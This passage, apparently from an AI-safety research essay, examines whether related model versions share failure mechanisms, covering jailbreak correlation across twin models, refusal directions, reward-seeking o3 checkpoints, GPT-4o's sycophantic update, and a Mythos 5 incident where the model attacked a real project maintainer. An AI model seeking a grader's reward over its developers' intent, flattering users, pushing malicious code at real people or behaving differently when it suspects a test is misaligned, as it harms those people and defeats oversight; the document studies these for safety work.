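(W + s·uvᵀ)x = Wx + s(v·x)u.

After a rank-1 update, the layer does what it did before and also adds u, in effect a steering vector, in proportion to how strongly v is present in the input. If v is present in inputs about a certain topic and u leads to refusal, the model will start refusing that topic even though every earlier circuit is still there. A rank-1 update can change every entry in the matrix, so a low-rank update need not be sparse.

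*Many Biases* shows that a small change can be enough to make a model follow hints. It computed the average difference between the activations of the Llama-3.1-8B base and its fine-tuned version at one layer, and added this single direction to the base. The base then followed hints on 87% of the test items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model, while a random direction had no such effect. The size of an update is still somewhat informative. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model, reinforcement learning changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion-parameter one, and the effect of hints did not change.

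Evidence on whether reasoning training reuses the base model's representations is mostly indirect. *The path not taken* reports that reinforcement learning barely rotates the main directions of the weight matrices, which would make it easier for the model to keep using the base's encoding. Huang and Cai's results also suggest reuse. Their collection includes five OLMo-3 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The base's pattern of yielding across moral stories predicted theirs with scores of 0.33 to 0.94, but the score was only 0.04 for the family's "Think" model, which went through all the usual stages. The result depends on the prompt format. For one of the five, the base's score fell from 0.81 to 0.20 with the chat template.

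Reinforcement learning can also improve different abilities in different models. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching for information. It divided the work into four roles, which were reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries, and extracting the final answer. An agent from before reinforcement learning and one from after it then shared these roles, and Selvendran tested all 16 ways of dividing them to see where the gains came from. Writing better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Smaller base models gained mainly from reasoning and deciding in combination. Extracting the answer accounted for more of the gain in larger models and in those that already gave well-formatted answers. Equal improvements in accuracy are therefore poor evidence that training changed the same part of two models.

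### Successive checkpoints of one run

Two checkpoints from the same reinforcement learning run can fail for different reasons, even though they are about as closely related as two different models can be. The later one was trained starting from the earlier one's weights, and the training procedure did not change in between.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained only capabilities, without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers intend or whatever it expects its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, to reward. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards good behavior, because either kind of model then behaves well.

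1. Make two copies of a checkpoint.
2. Fine-tune the first on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards one behavior and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
3. Fine-tune the second on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behavior.

The documents describe what each party wants, not how a model responds. The behavior will be more common in the first copy if the model follows the grader, and more common in the second if it follows the leadership. The researchers checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained each to please a different party, either the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

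One test made the o3 checkpoints choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a programming task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before this fine-tuning, both checkpoints often broke the promise, the late one close to 87% of the time and the early one well above 40%. The late checkpoint's behavior depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, and the early one's much less, a difference that the rates alone don't show. Changing those beliefs might therefore nearly eliminate the fault in the late checkpoint but do far less for the early one.

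The trend also appeared in coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. Comparisons without the grader, such as users against leadership, changed relatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The method measures what a behavior depends on but does not locate any circuit. The invented documents may also have had side effects. Both sets made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they mention honesty so often.

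Not every run shows this change. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji describes a course project that applied the method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not replicate the effect. The developer of a new model therefore cannot infer from o3's results whether a late checkpoint is a reward-seeker.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue for the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. If a run has 10,000 training steps spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind can earn reward in only 100 steps, whereas working out what the grader rewards could help in all of them. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start. Testing this on real models requires a way to measure what training favors.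 Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

If the hypothesis about varied training holds for large models, failures with separate causes may come to share one as training continues. An early checkpoint might cheat on programming tests because of one narrow habit and flatter users because of another, while a later checkpoint does both because it is trying to satisfy a grader. A probe or repair built for an early habit could then miss the later cause, even though both checkpoints come from the same run.

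## Training again from scratch, at the same size or larger

A developer can also make a new version by repeating the training recipe from a new random start, often with more parameters. The new model inherits no weights, so premise 3, that models with a shared lineage usually keep their mechanisms, depends on how reliably repeated training produces the same mechanism.

### Equal scores, different weaknesses

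Repeated training runs can produce models that score alike but fail differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on the standard test. The developer gets one of these models by chance, along with any properties that the test does not measure.

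D'Amour and Heller (2021) summarize an experiment in which researchers trained fifty image classifiers on the same data and changed only the seed. The classifiers performed almost equally well on ordinary photographs. On photographs with blur, pixelation or other corruption, their accuracy on some tests varied by orders of magnitude more than it did on ordinary ones. The performance of models that detect eye disease in diabetics also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on standard tests.

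Language models show the same effect. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) repeated the pretraining of Google's early language model BERT with different seeds, and measured gender bias in systems built on each copy. The average score was 0.45, with a spread of 0.11 between pretraining seeds. If the seed had made no difference, the spread would have been about 0.05.

### Twin models and the jailbreaks that work on them

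Chang and colleagues tested whether a second pretraining run reproduces the weaknesses of the first, using models trained to refuse harmful requests. They started with 1-billion-parameter base models from DataDecide, a public collection with three pretraining runs, differing only in seed, on each of 25 datasets. They then gave each of the 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

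Two models built on one base model are called "twins", after identical twins. Comparing twins with pairs from separate runs on the same data shows the effect of sharing a run, and comparing pairs that share data with pairs that don't shows the effect of the data. All 150 models have the same architecture and post-training, so even those with different pretraining data share much of their recipe.

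The researchers collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and an automated judge identified the refusals. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that are not refusals. If two models' vulnerabilities correlate strongly across the prompts, the same jailbreaks tend to work on both.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a model's vulnerability, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, the researchers compared each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones, which gave a reliability ρ for that model. They then divided the raw correlation r between models A and B by the reliability of the two measurements:

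r_corrected = r / √(ρ_A ρ_B).

In one group of 16 models, the raw correlation between twins was 0.932 and the corrected correlation was 0.985, which implies a reliability of about 0.95.

| What the two models share, besides architecture and post-training | Corrected correlation | Chance that a prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
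| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Here, a prompt "reliably breaks" a model if it gets past the model's refusal in at least 90% of attempts. Sharing a training run raised the correlation by 0.173, while sharing only the training data raised it by 0.032. In all 25 datasets, the correlation was strongest between twins and weakest between models trained on different data.

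A correlation of 0.811 is still high. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run with the same data, and only about 8% less often on a model with different data. Most of this agreement therefore does not come from shared pretraining data, since some jailbreaks work well on all these models.

The researchers removed this common part for 1,212 of the prompts, each combining one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates. For each model, they estimated how effective each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both estimates. On these prompts, the difference in correlation between twins and same-data models grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Twins therefore also respond similarly to particular combinations of template and request, much more than separate runs do.

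The attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on its twin in 67% of cases, but it worked best on another run with the same data in only 27%. From the pattern of a model's vulnerabilities on 50 random prompts, the researchers could pick out its twin among all 75 runs 98% of the time. They tested this only on twins with the same kind of post-training, so it may not work after a different kind of fine-tuning.

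The judge made many errors. It put the average vulnerability at 53%, and a check against human labels lowered this to about 28%. But when two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, the correlation between twins was still 0.156 higher than between models from separate runs. The result also held with different safety data and in models with 150 and 300 million parameters.

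All of these models come from one family, and none has more than 1 billion parameters or has gone through reinforcement learning. A larger study would be expensive but possible. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights, though it compared them on ordinary benchmarks rather than on safety. Chang and colleagues estimate that each of those runs took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

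### Repeating a run with its own seed

Training again with the same seed does not reproduce the same model. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these small differences can grow over a long training run.

Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their base models twice more from the same seed. They kept the original's starting weights and data order but used different hardware and software. After post-training, models from different runs of this seed correlated at 0.844. On the same dataset, models from different seeds correlated at 0.814 and twins at 0.985, so reusing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between them. The hardware change was probably not the main reason the rest of the gap remained, because models from the two new runs, which used the same hardware as each other, still correlated at only 0.851.

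The researchers also trained two base models that each combined the starting weights of one existing model with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only their starting weights, 0.822 between models that shared only their data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither. This comparison involved only four base models, so it could have missed a small effect.

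In the subliminal learning experiments, by contrast, sharing random starting weights clearly helped a preference pass from one Pythia model to another. Those experiments measured how easily one model picks up a trait by training on another's outputs, whereas Chang and colleagues measured how similar two models are when neither has learned from the other. Shared starting weights may make two models' internal encodings more compatible without giving them the same weaknesses.

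The presumption that A and B fail by the same mechanism therefore depends heavily on whether B was built on A's trained weights, and very little on whether the two runs used the same seed. An investigator who sees identical settings in two training records should not treat the models as copies.

### Similar failure rates

The pretraining data matter more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues calculated each model's average vulnerability over all the jailbreaks and attributed 49% of the variance between models to the dataset, 32% to the particular pretraining run, and 19% to the order of the post-training examples. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%.

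Average vulnerability differed little between the 25 datasets, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, probably because every model had the same safety training. A single model typically differed from its dataset's average by about as much, 3.4 points. As a result, a researcher who compared two datasets using one model from each would have ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time.

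Models trained with different random seeds can have similar average scores across many tasks but differ more on individual ones. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with three seeds and found that their average benchmark scores differed by at most 0.5 points, while their scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6. An extra stage of training on artificial data improved the average score with every seed, but its effect on the grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found much larger variation in the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when only the starting weights changed.

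Occasionally a run fails altogether. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight models with an ordinary recipe, changing only the starting weights and data order, and three of them were clearly worse at predicting text. A developer would notice a failure that large before release, but could more easily miss a somewhat higher failure rate on one narrow kind of prompt.

### How refusal works in separate runs

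Two models can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks and still refuse in the same way internally. Chang and colleagues examined this by comparing the refusal directions of twelve models, four from each of three pretraining runs on the same dataset.

Twins had nearly identical directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Between separate runs the average was −0.021, as expected for unrelated directions. This low similarity is weak evidence about whether the mechanism differs, because each run develops its own internal coordinates.

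The researchers therefore tested whether one model's direction also controls refusal in another. Removing a model's own direction raised the share of plain harmful requests it failed to refuse from an average of 26% to 94%. They measured the effect of a borrowed direction relative to this:

T = (rise after removing the borrowed direction) / (rise after removing the model's own direction).

To translate between two runs, they gave both models the same instructions and found the rotation that best mapped one model's activations onto the other's. A rotation turns the whole space rigidly, so it has much less freedom to create a match than an arbitrary fitted mapping. As a control, they fitted a second rotation to activations from mismatched instructions.

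| Borrowed direction | Average T |
|---|---|
| From another model built on the same base model | 1.01 |
| From a separate run, unchanged | 0.00 |
| From a separate run, rotated | 0.90 |
| From a separate run, rotated with the mismatched fit | 0.04 |

In 11 of the 12 models, the rotated direction passed a test that the researchers had set in advance. This is good evidence that separate training runs produce the same general mechanism, a single direction that controls refusal, in different coordinates.

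About half of the activations used to fit the rotation came from the standard formatting tokens that surround every prompt, which weakens the evidence. In a check on the models from one of the three runs, fitting without these tokens reduced the similarity between the rotated direction and the model's own direction from at least 0.92 to at most 0.30. The effect of a transferred direction also did not depend closely on how similar it was to the model's own. Chang and colleagues conclude that the direction can be transferred between runs, but not that it is the same direction the other model uses.

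They then asked why the models fall for different jailbreaks if they refuse in such a similar way. For a pair of models M and O from separate runs, the experiment went as follows:

1. Give both models the same prompt, and measure how strongly it activates each model's own refusal direction in a late layer, relative to that model's usual range.
2. While M answers, shift its activations along its own direction so that this value matches O's.
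3. Do this for all 3,212 jailbreaks, and compare the edited model M′ with O.

They expressed the result as the share of the gap between separate runs and twins that the edit closed:

share closed = [r(M′, O) − r(M, O)] / [r(M, M's twin) − r(M, O)].

Over 12 pairs, the average was 0.49. In the first three pairs, M's correlation with O rose from between 0.80 and 0.84 to about 0.90, compared with a correlation of about 0.98 between M and its own twin. When the researchers gave O's values to the wrong prompts, M became less like O than before. A single number per prompt, how strongly it activates the refusal direction, therefore accounts for about half of the difference in which jailbreaks work.

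This result covers one dataset, one model size and one layer, and the other half of the difference remains unexplained. Still, it shows how two models can share a mechanism even if different prompts trigger it in each. Both models refuse when the signal along a certain direction is strong enough, but a given jailbreak may weaken that signal in only one of them.

A detector for harmful requests was less consistent across runs. The researchers computed a "harm direction" for each of the 75 runs from the activations at the last token of the same harmful and harmless instructions. In 71 runs, the direction mostly tracked which token the instruction ended with. Most of the harmful examples ended in a word, and most of the harmless ones did not. In the other four runs, it tracked something else that the researchers could not identify. A developer who applied the same procedure to a new run could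 therefore get a detector that responds to something different, without any sign of the change.

### Features in different coordinates

Rotations also help to match the features that models use. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models that had different seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and used it to reconstruct another's activations. The autoencoder did worse than guessing the average activation every time, but after a single rotation it did almost as well as it had on the model it was trained on.

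These rotations were as large as random ones. The distance between a rotation R and no rotation at all, the identity I, is given by

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where d is the number of dimensions and tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries of R. For a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so the distance is about √(2d). In these models d is 512, which gives 32, and McCann's measurements were within 0.1% of this value. An unrotated tool from one run is therefore no better aligned with another run than a tool pointing in a random direction.

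In McCann's experiments on Pythia models, steering vectors from another training run had the opposite of their intended effect unless they were rotated first. Chang and colleagues found that an unrotated refusal direction had almost no effect, rather than a reversed one.

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on its random seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that some features did not reappear when they trained a second autoencoder on the same model, though the features that did reappear carried most of the useful information. If a feature from model A is missing in model B, an investigator should therefore first check whether it reappears in a second autoencoder trained on A.

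### Mechanisms that only some runs acquire

Chang and colleagues found the refusal direction in every run they examined, perhaps because all the models had been trained to refuse. Other mechanisms form in only some runs.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. In one test, the model sees a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. At the smaller sizes, some seeds learned to do this and others never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

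When a model did acquire the ability, it acquired it abruptly, as certain attention heads learned which tokens to attend to. The researchers recovered most of the improvement by copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that had the ability into the checkpoint just before it. The runs without the ability had presumably never learned these patterns. Each test used a single prompt, but the researchers report that larger sets of prompts gave broadly the same results.

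In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found the same all-or-nothing pattern with many more seeds. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that works for longer numbers and those that had not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

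They also randomized the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained each model 80 times, with 10% of the data coming from a multiple-choice test. Some copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they did not give valid answers, while others scored 25% or more, which is at least as good as guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer in the right format. Copies of each model still shared most of their pretrained weights, so they probably varied less than models from complete pretraining runs would.

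These results change how an investigator should reason from A to B. When B only repeats the recipe, A is one sample of what the recipe produces, and B is another. If an investigator has no prior view about how often a recipe produces a mechanism, and k out of n runs have it, a standard estimate of the chance that the next run will have it is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

If we have examined only A and found the mechanism there, this gives 2/3. If we have found it in ten runs out of ten, as with the repetition ability in the larger Pythia models, it gives 11/12, or about 92%. Studying A in greater depth would not raise the first figure much, but examining a second and third run would.

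An investigator usually has some prior view of which mechanisms will form again. Widely useful ones, such as Trott's previous-token heads, are likely to form in every run, but training puts less pressure on how a model handles rare inputs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much the predictions of Pythia models trained from five random seeds differed during training. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models' predictions grew less alike even as each model got better at predicting text. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smallest did not.

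At the end of training, the models agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, they agreed less than they had before training began, when they all gave nearly equal probability to every word. Repeating a training recipe therefore gives the least support to the presumption of a shared mechanism when the failures are on unusual inputs.

### The same circuit at several sizes

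Developers seldom repeat a recipe exactly, and more often use a similar one to train a larger model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied how circuits change with size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same dataset. It used four simple tasks, including the name completion ("Mary" or "John") that Gupta and colleagues studied.

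For each task, they scored every connection in a model by how much it contributed to the answer, and kept the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the whole model's performance. They repeated this at many checkpoints, so the study covers changes within a training run as well as differences between model sizes.

Individual heads gained and lost roles during a run. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the right name to the output after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, another head replaced the main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12". The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed, because other heads compensated.

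The algorithm was much more stable. For the names task, the researchers measured how much each step depended on the kinds of head that the algorithm requires. These scores stayed fairly constant after the circuit formed, and most were above 50%. They were also high in the larger models, which used almost the same algorithm. One difference was that the smallest model that could do the task lacked the larger models' heads for detecting repeated words.

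Larger models generally used more components for the same task, and circuit size correlated with model size at 0.6 to 0.9. A repair that disables every relevant head in a small model might therefore leave part of a larger model's circuit working.

Tigges and colleagues warn that their tasks were easy enough for small models, and that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. The behaviors that worry developers, such as deceiving a user, are more complicated than choosing between two names. The study is good evidence that simple, widely useful algorithms recur at different sizes in one family, but we can't infer much from it about complex failures.

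### Where the parts are in a larger model

Even when the algorithm is the same, its location may change with size. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) studied how models link a word such as "what" to the gap it fills later in a sentence, as in "I know what Mary bought". At each Pythia size, one mechanism handled several constructions of this kind, but models with more layers had it in earlier layers. It was in similar places in the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, which have the same number of layers, so its location seems to depend more on the number of layers than on the number of parameters.

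*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a more abrupt change. Venkatesh switched off attention heads one at a time in three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models to find the head that mattered most for the names task.

| Model | Number of layers | Layer of the most important head, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 23 |
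| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0 |

In Pythia, the most important head stayed near the middle of the model or a little later. In Qwen2.5, it was in the last layer of the smallest model but in the first layer of the two larger ones. Fact recall followed a similar pattern. Switching off all the attention heads in the first layer reduced accuracy by 36% in the smallest Qwen model and by 97% and 93% in the two larger ones.

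This does not prove that the larger Qwen models find names or facts in their first layer. Every later layer depends on the first one's output, so switching off a head there may damage information that a later circuit needs. Venkatesh also used only 20 sentences to rank the heads for the names task. Even so, someone who had studied only the smallest model would have looked for the larger models' most important head at the wrong end of the network.

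Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families mainly to how they compute attention. Each attention head in Pythia has its own keys and values, which determine which words the head can find and what it copies from them, while in Qwen2.5 several heads share the same ones. The two families also differ in their training data and other parts of the recipe, so this explanation needs a test on models that differ only in their attention. If it is right, changing the attention design between versions weakens the presumption that they fail by the same mechanism, even if the training data stay the same.

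When two versions share only a training recipe, an investigator can reasonably expect similar overall failure rates and the same simple, widely useful algorithms, especially in larger models. There is much less reason to expect the same jailbreaks to work on both versions, and almost no reason to expect the same attention heads or directions in the same places. A mechanism that causes a rare failure in the first version may not have formed in the second.

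## Using the presumption in an investigation

A developer that holds both versions can test B directly, so it needs the presumption mainly to decide what to test first and what to do with B before the results arrive. Testing is harder in other situations. An outside investigator may be able to send B prompts but not inspect its weights. Someone asking whether last year's version harmed a user may find that the developer has withdrawn it. A developer planning the next version has to decide whether to change the training recipe before there is a model to test.

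### Tracing what changed between versions

Steel's comparative process tracing applies fairly directly to AI models. Developers have an advantage over toxicologists because they can keep a record of everything they did between A and B.

Suppose A complies with harmful requests phrased as role-play, and an investigator has traced the failure to the second of three stages that produce a refusal. Early layers detect that the request is harmful, middle layers turn this into activity along a refusal direction, and late layers turn that activity into a refusal. Role-play weakens the middle stage. The developer made B by training A on more examples of refusal, quantizing the result to 4 bits and adding a filter that blocks some answers. The investigator can then proceed as follows.

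1. List everything that changed between A and B, including filters, system prompts and tools outside the weights.
2. For each change, mark the stages of the mechanism that it could affect.
3. Test those stages in B.
4. Look for anything in B that could mask the mechanism.

| Change | What it could affect | Test on B |
|---|---|---|
| More refusal training | Mostly the middle stage | Measure activity along B's own refusal direction on the role-play prompts |
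| 4-bit quantization | Stages that rely on weak features, and the effect of the new refusal training | Run the same prompts at full precision and at 4 bits |
| Answer filter | Only what the user sees | Switch off the filter and repeat the prompts |

The second column is a judgment, since fine-tuning can in principle change any weight, so it is still worth doing a quick check on the early layers, such as running A's probe for harmful requests on B.

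Steel's advice to compare a late stage can save work here too. If role-play affects the answer only by weakening the refusal signal, investigators can measure that signal in B without checking the earlier stages separately. But when Chang and colleagues matched this signal between models from separate runs, this removed only about half of the difference in which jailbreaks worked on each model. A match at this stage is good evidence about B, but B may also reach the same failure in other ways.

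For the last step, the investigator can patch A's faulty activations into B to see whether B's later layers still respond to them. Brief retraining is another option, since a failure that returns quickly was probably masked, as the plot twists were in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

A repair to A also belongs on the list of changes. In his review of Steel's book, Trott describes an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. Landowners then had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbors, and the economic ties between the two groups broke down. An accurate account of the village from before the project would no longer have been accurate afterward. Likewise, a diagnosis of A from before its repair may not describe the repaired model or any version built on it.

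The procedure saves little work if B comes from a new pretraining run, because that change could affect every stage. Investigators without access to the weights cannot test the internal stages. They can still vary the inputs that A's failure depended on, as Anthropic did when it added a domain record to a transcript, and see whether B responds the same way.

### How much one test should change the estimate

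Suppose an investigator starts out 80% confident that B has the mechanism M. A test detects M in 90% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm in 20% of those that don't. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works with any others. After a positive result, the probability that B has M is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.76,

or about 95%. After a negative result, it is

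(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.24,

or about 33%. So a fairly good test that finds nothing still leaves a one-in-three chance that the mechanism is there.

Masking makes a negative result even weaker evidence that B lacks M. Suppose that if B has M, there is a 50% chance that it also masks M. If the test detects masked M only 20% of the time, no more often than it gives a false alarm, its overall detection rate falls from 90% to 55%.

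| Starting point | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, no masking | 95% | 33% |
| 80%, even chance of masking | 92% | 69% |
| 50%, no masking | 82% | 11% |

The possibility of masking makes a negative result much less reassuring but barely changes what a positive result means. The last row might suit cases where B shares only a training recipe with A, because the presumption is already weaker there.

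A second negative result from an independent test would lower the first row from 33% to about 6%. Repeating the same test would not, because whatever hid the mechanism the first time would probably hide it again. If the 80% already reflects how alike A and B behave, another test of that similarity adds less evidence than the formula implies.

### GPT-4o: comparing an update with the version before it

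In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25, changed the system prompt on April 27 to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

The previous version was noticeably less sycophantic, so something that had changed probably caused the increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists candidate changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment. It did not report retraining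 the model with each change removed in turn, which would have been a stronger test.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Three changes can be added singly, in three different pairs, or all together, so a developer who tests only single changes leaves four of the seven combinations untested. An investigator who marks the stages each change could affect should look especially closely at stages that several changes could affect.

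If the main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, some tendency toward it probably already existed during training. This fits the evidence that base models also follow users' hints. Comparing the two versions helped explain why the behavior became worse, but it didn't show that the earlier version lacked the mechanism. Restoring that version may only have reduced the mechanism's effect.

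The case also shows that a predecessor's good behavior is weak evidence that its successor will behave well. OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.

### Mythos 5: fewer attacks and more suspicion of a test

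The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked a real GitHub project. AISI ran it 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

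Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether other models would do the same, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Each exercise gave the model a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and read its reasoning in the other runs to see why it held back.

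| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
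| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The drop after Mythos 5 may not mean that Anthropic removed the fault. The newer Claude models raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed. Both explanations could be partly right.

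Suppose that Opus 5 never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did, in 60% of runs. Its attack rate would then be 60% × (1 − s), where s is the share of runs in which it suspects a test. Suspicion could explain the whole drop to 1% only if s were about 98%, but it could easily explain a large part of the drop. We can't tell how much from the models' written reasoning, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down. A developer with the weights could look for a direction in the model's activations that tracks this suspicion, steer against it, and count the attacks again.

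A second experiment gives more reason for caution. The researchers restarted the original incident just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, giving it a summary of the work so far and a simulated internet. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run, though when asked separately, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

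Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also frequently continued the attack in the replay, although they had almost never delivered malicious code in the broader experiment. The researchers counted preparations for an attack as continuing it. In the broader experiment, the model had to choose an outside target itself, while in the replay it took over after another model had chosen one and begun to act. The newer models may have become less willing to start an attack but no less prone to continue one. Or a summary of Mythos 5's work may lead almost any model to continue the plan, whatever that model's lineage. Opus 5.5 didn't attack in either experiment, but it also showed more awareness that the replay might be a test.

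When asked whether the maintainer was real, the models often gave poor reasons for saying no, such as a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. Mythos 5 gave such reasons most often, but the mix of reasons was often similar in Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The three might share a biased way of reasoning that is stronger in Mythos 5, but this is weak evidence for it because all three were responding to the same details of the same incident. If an unrelated model gave the same mix of reasons, that would suggest the mix came from the incident.

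The GPT models show why the reason for a good result matters. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the broader experiment, but the reasons it gave were mostly practical obstacles, and more capable models can overcome more of those. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did attack, although Astra's 32% attack rate is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Anyone who had inferred from GPT-5.5's result that its successors would not attack would still have been wrong.

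Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning but lacked information about their training. Without the training records, an outsider cannot tell which of the newer Claude models inherited weights from Mythos 5, or what Anthropic changed in between.

### Warning about a relative and clearing it

An investigator can use lineage to warn about model B on weaker evidence than clearing B would require, partly because a warning needs only one likely route to failure, while clearing B means ruling out all of them. If model A fails by mechanism M and B inherited A's weights, B may well have M too. But even if A is sound, B can have acquired a fault in its own training. A medical example is the drug TGN1412, which looked safe in monkeys with matching receptors but caused severe reactions in human volunteers.

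The other reason is cost. Let p be the probability that B has the mechanism, L the loss that a warning would prevent if it does, and C the cost of a needless warning. A warning is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + L).

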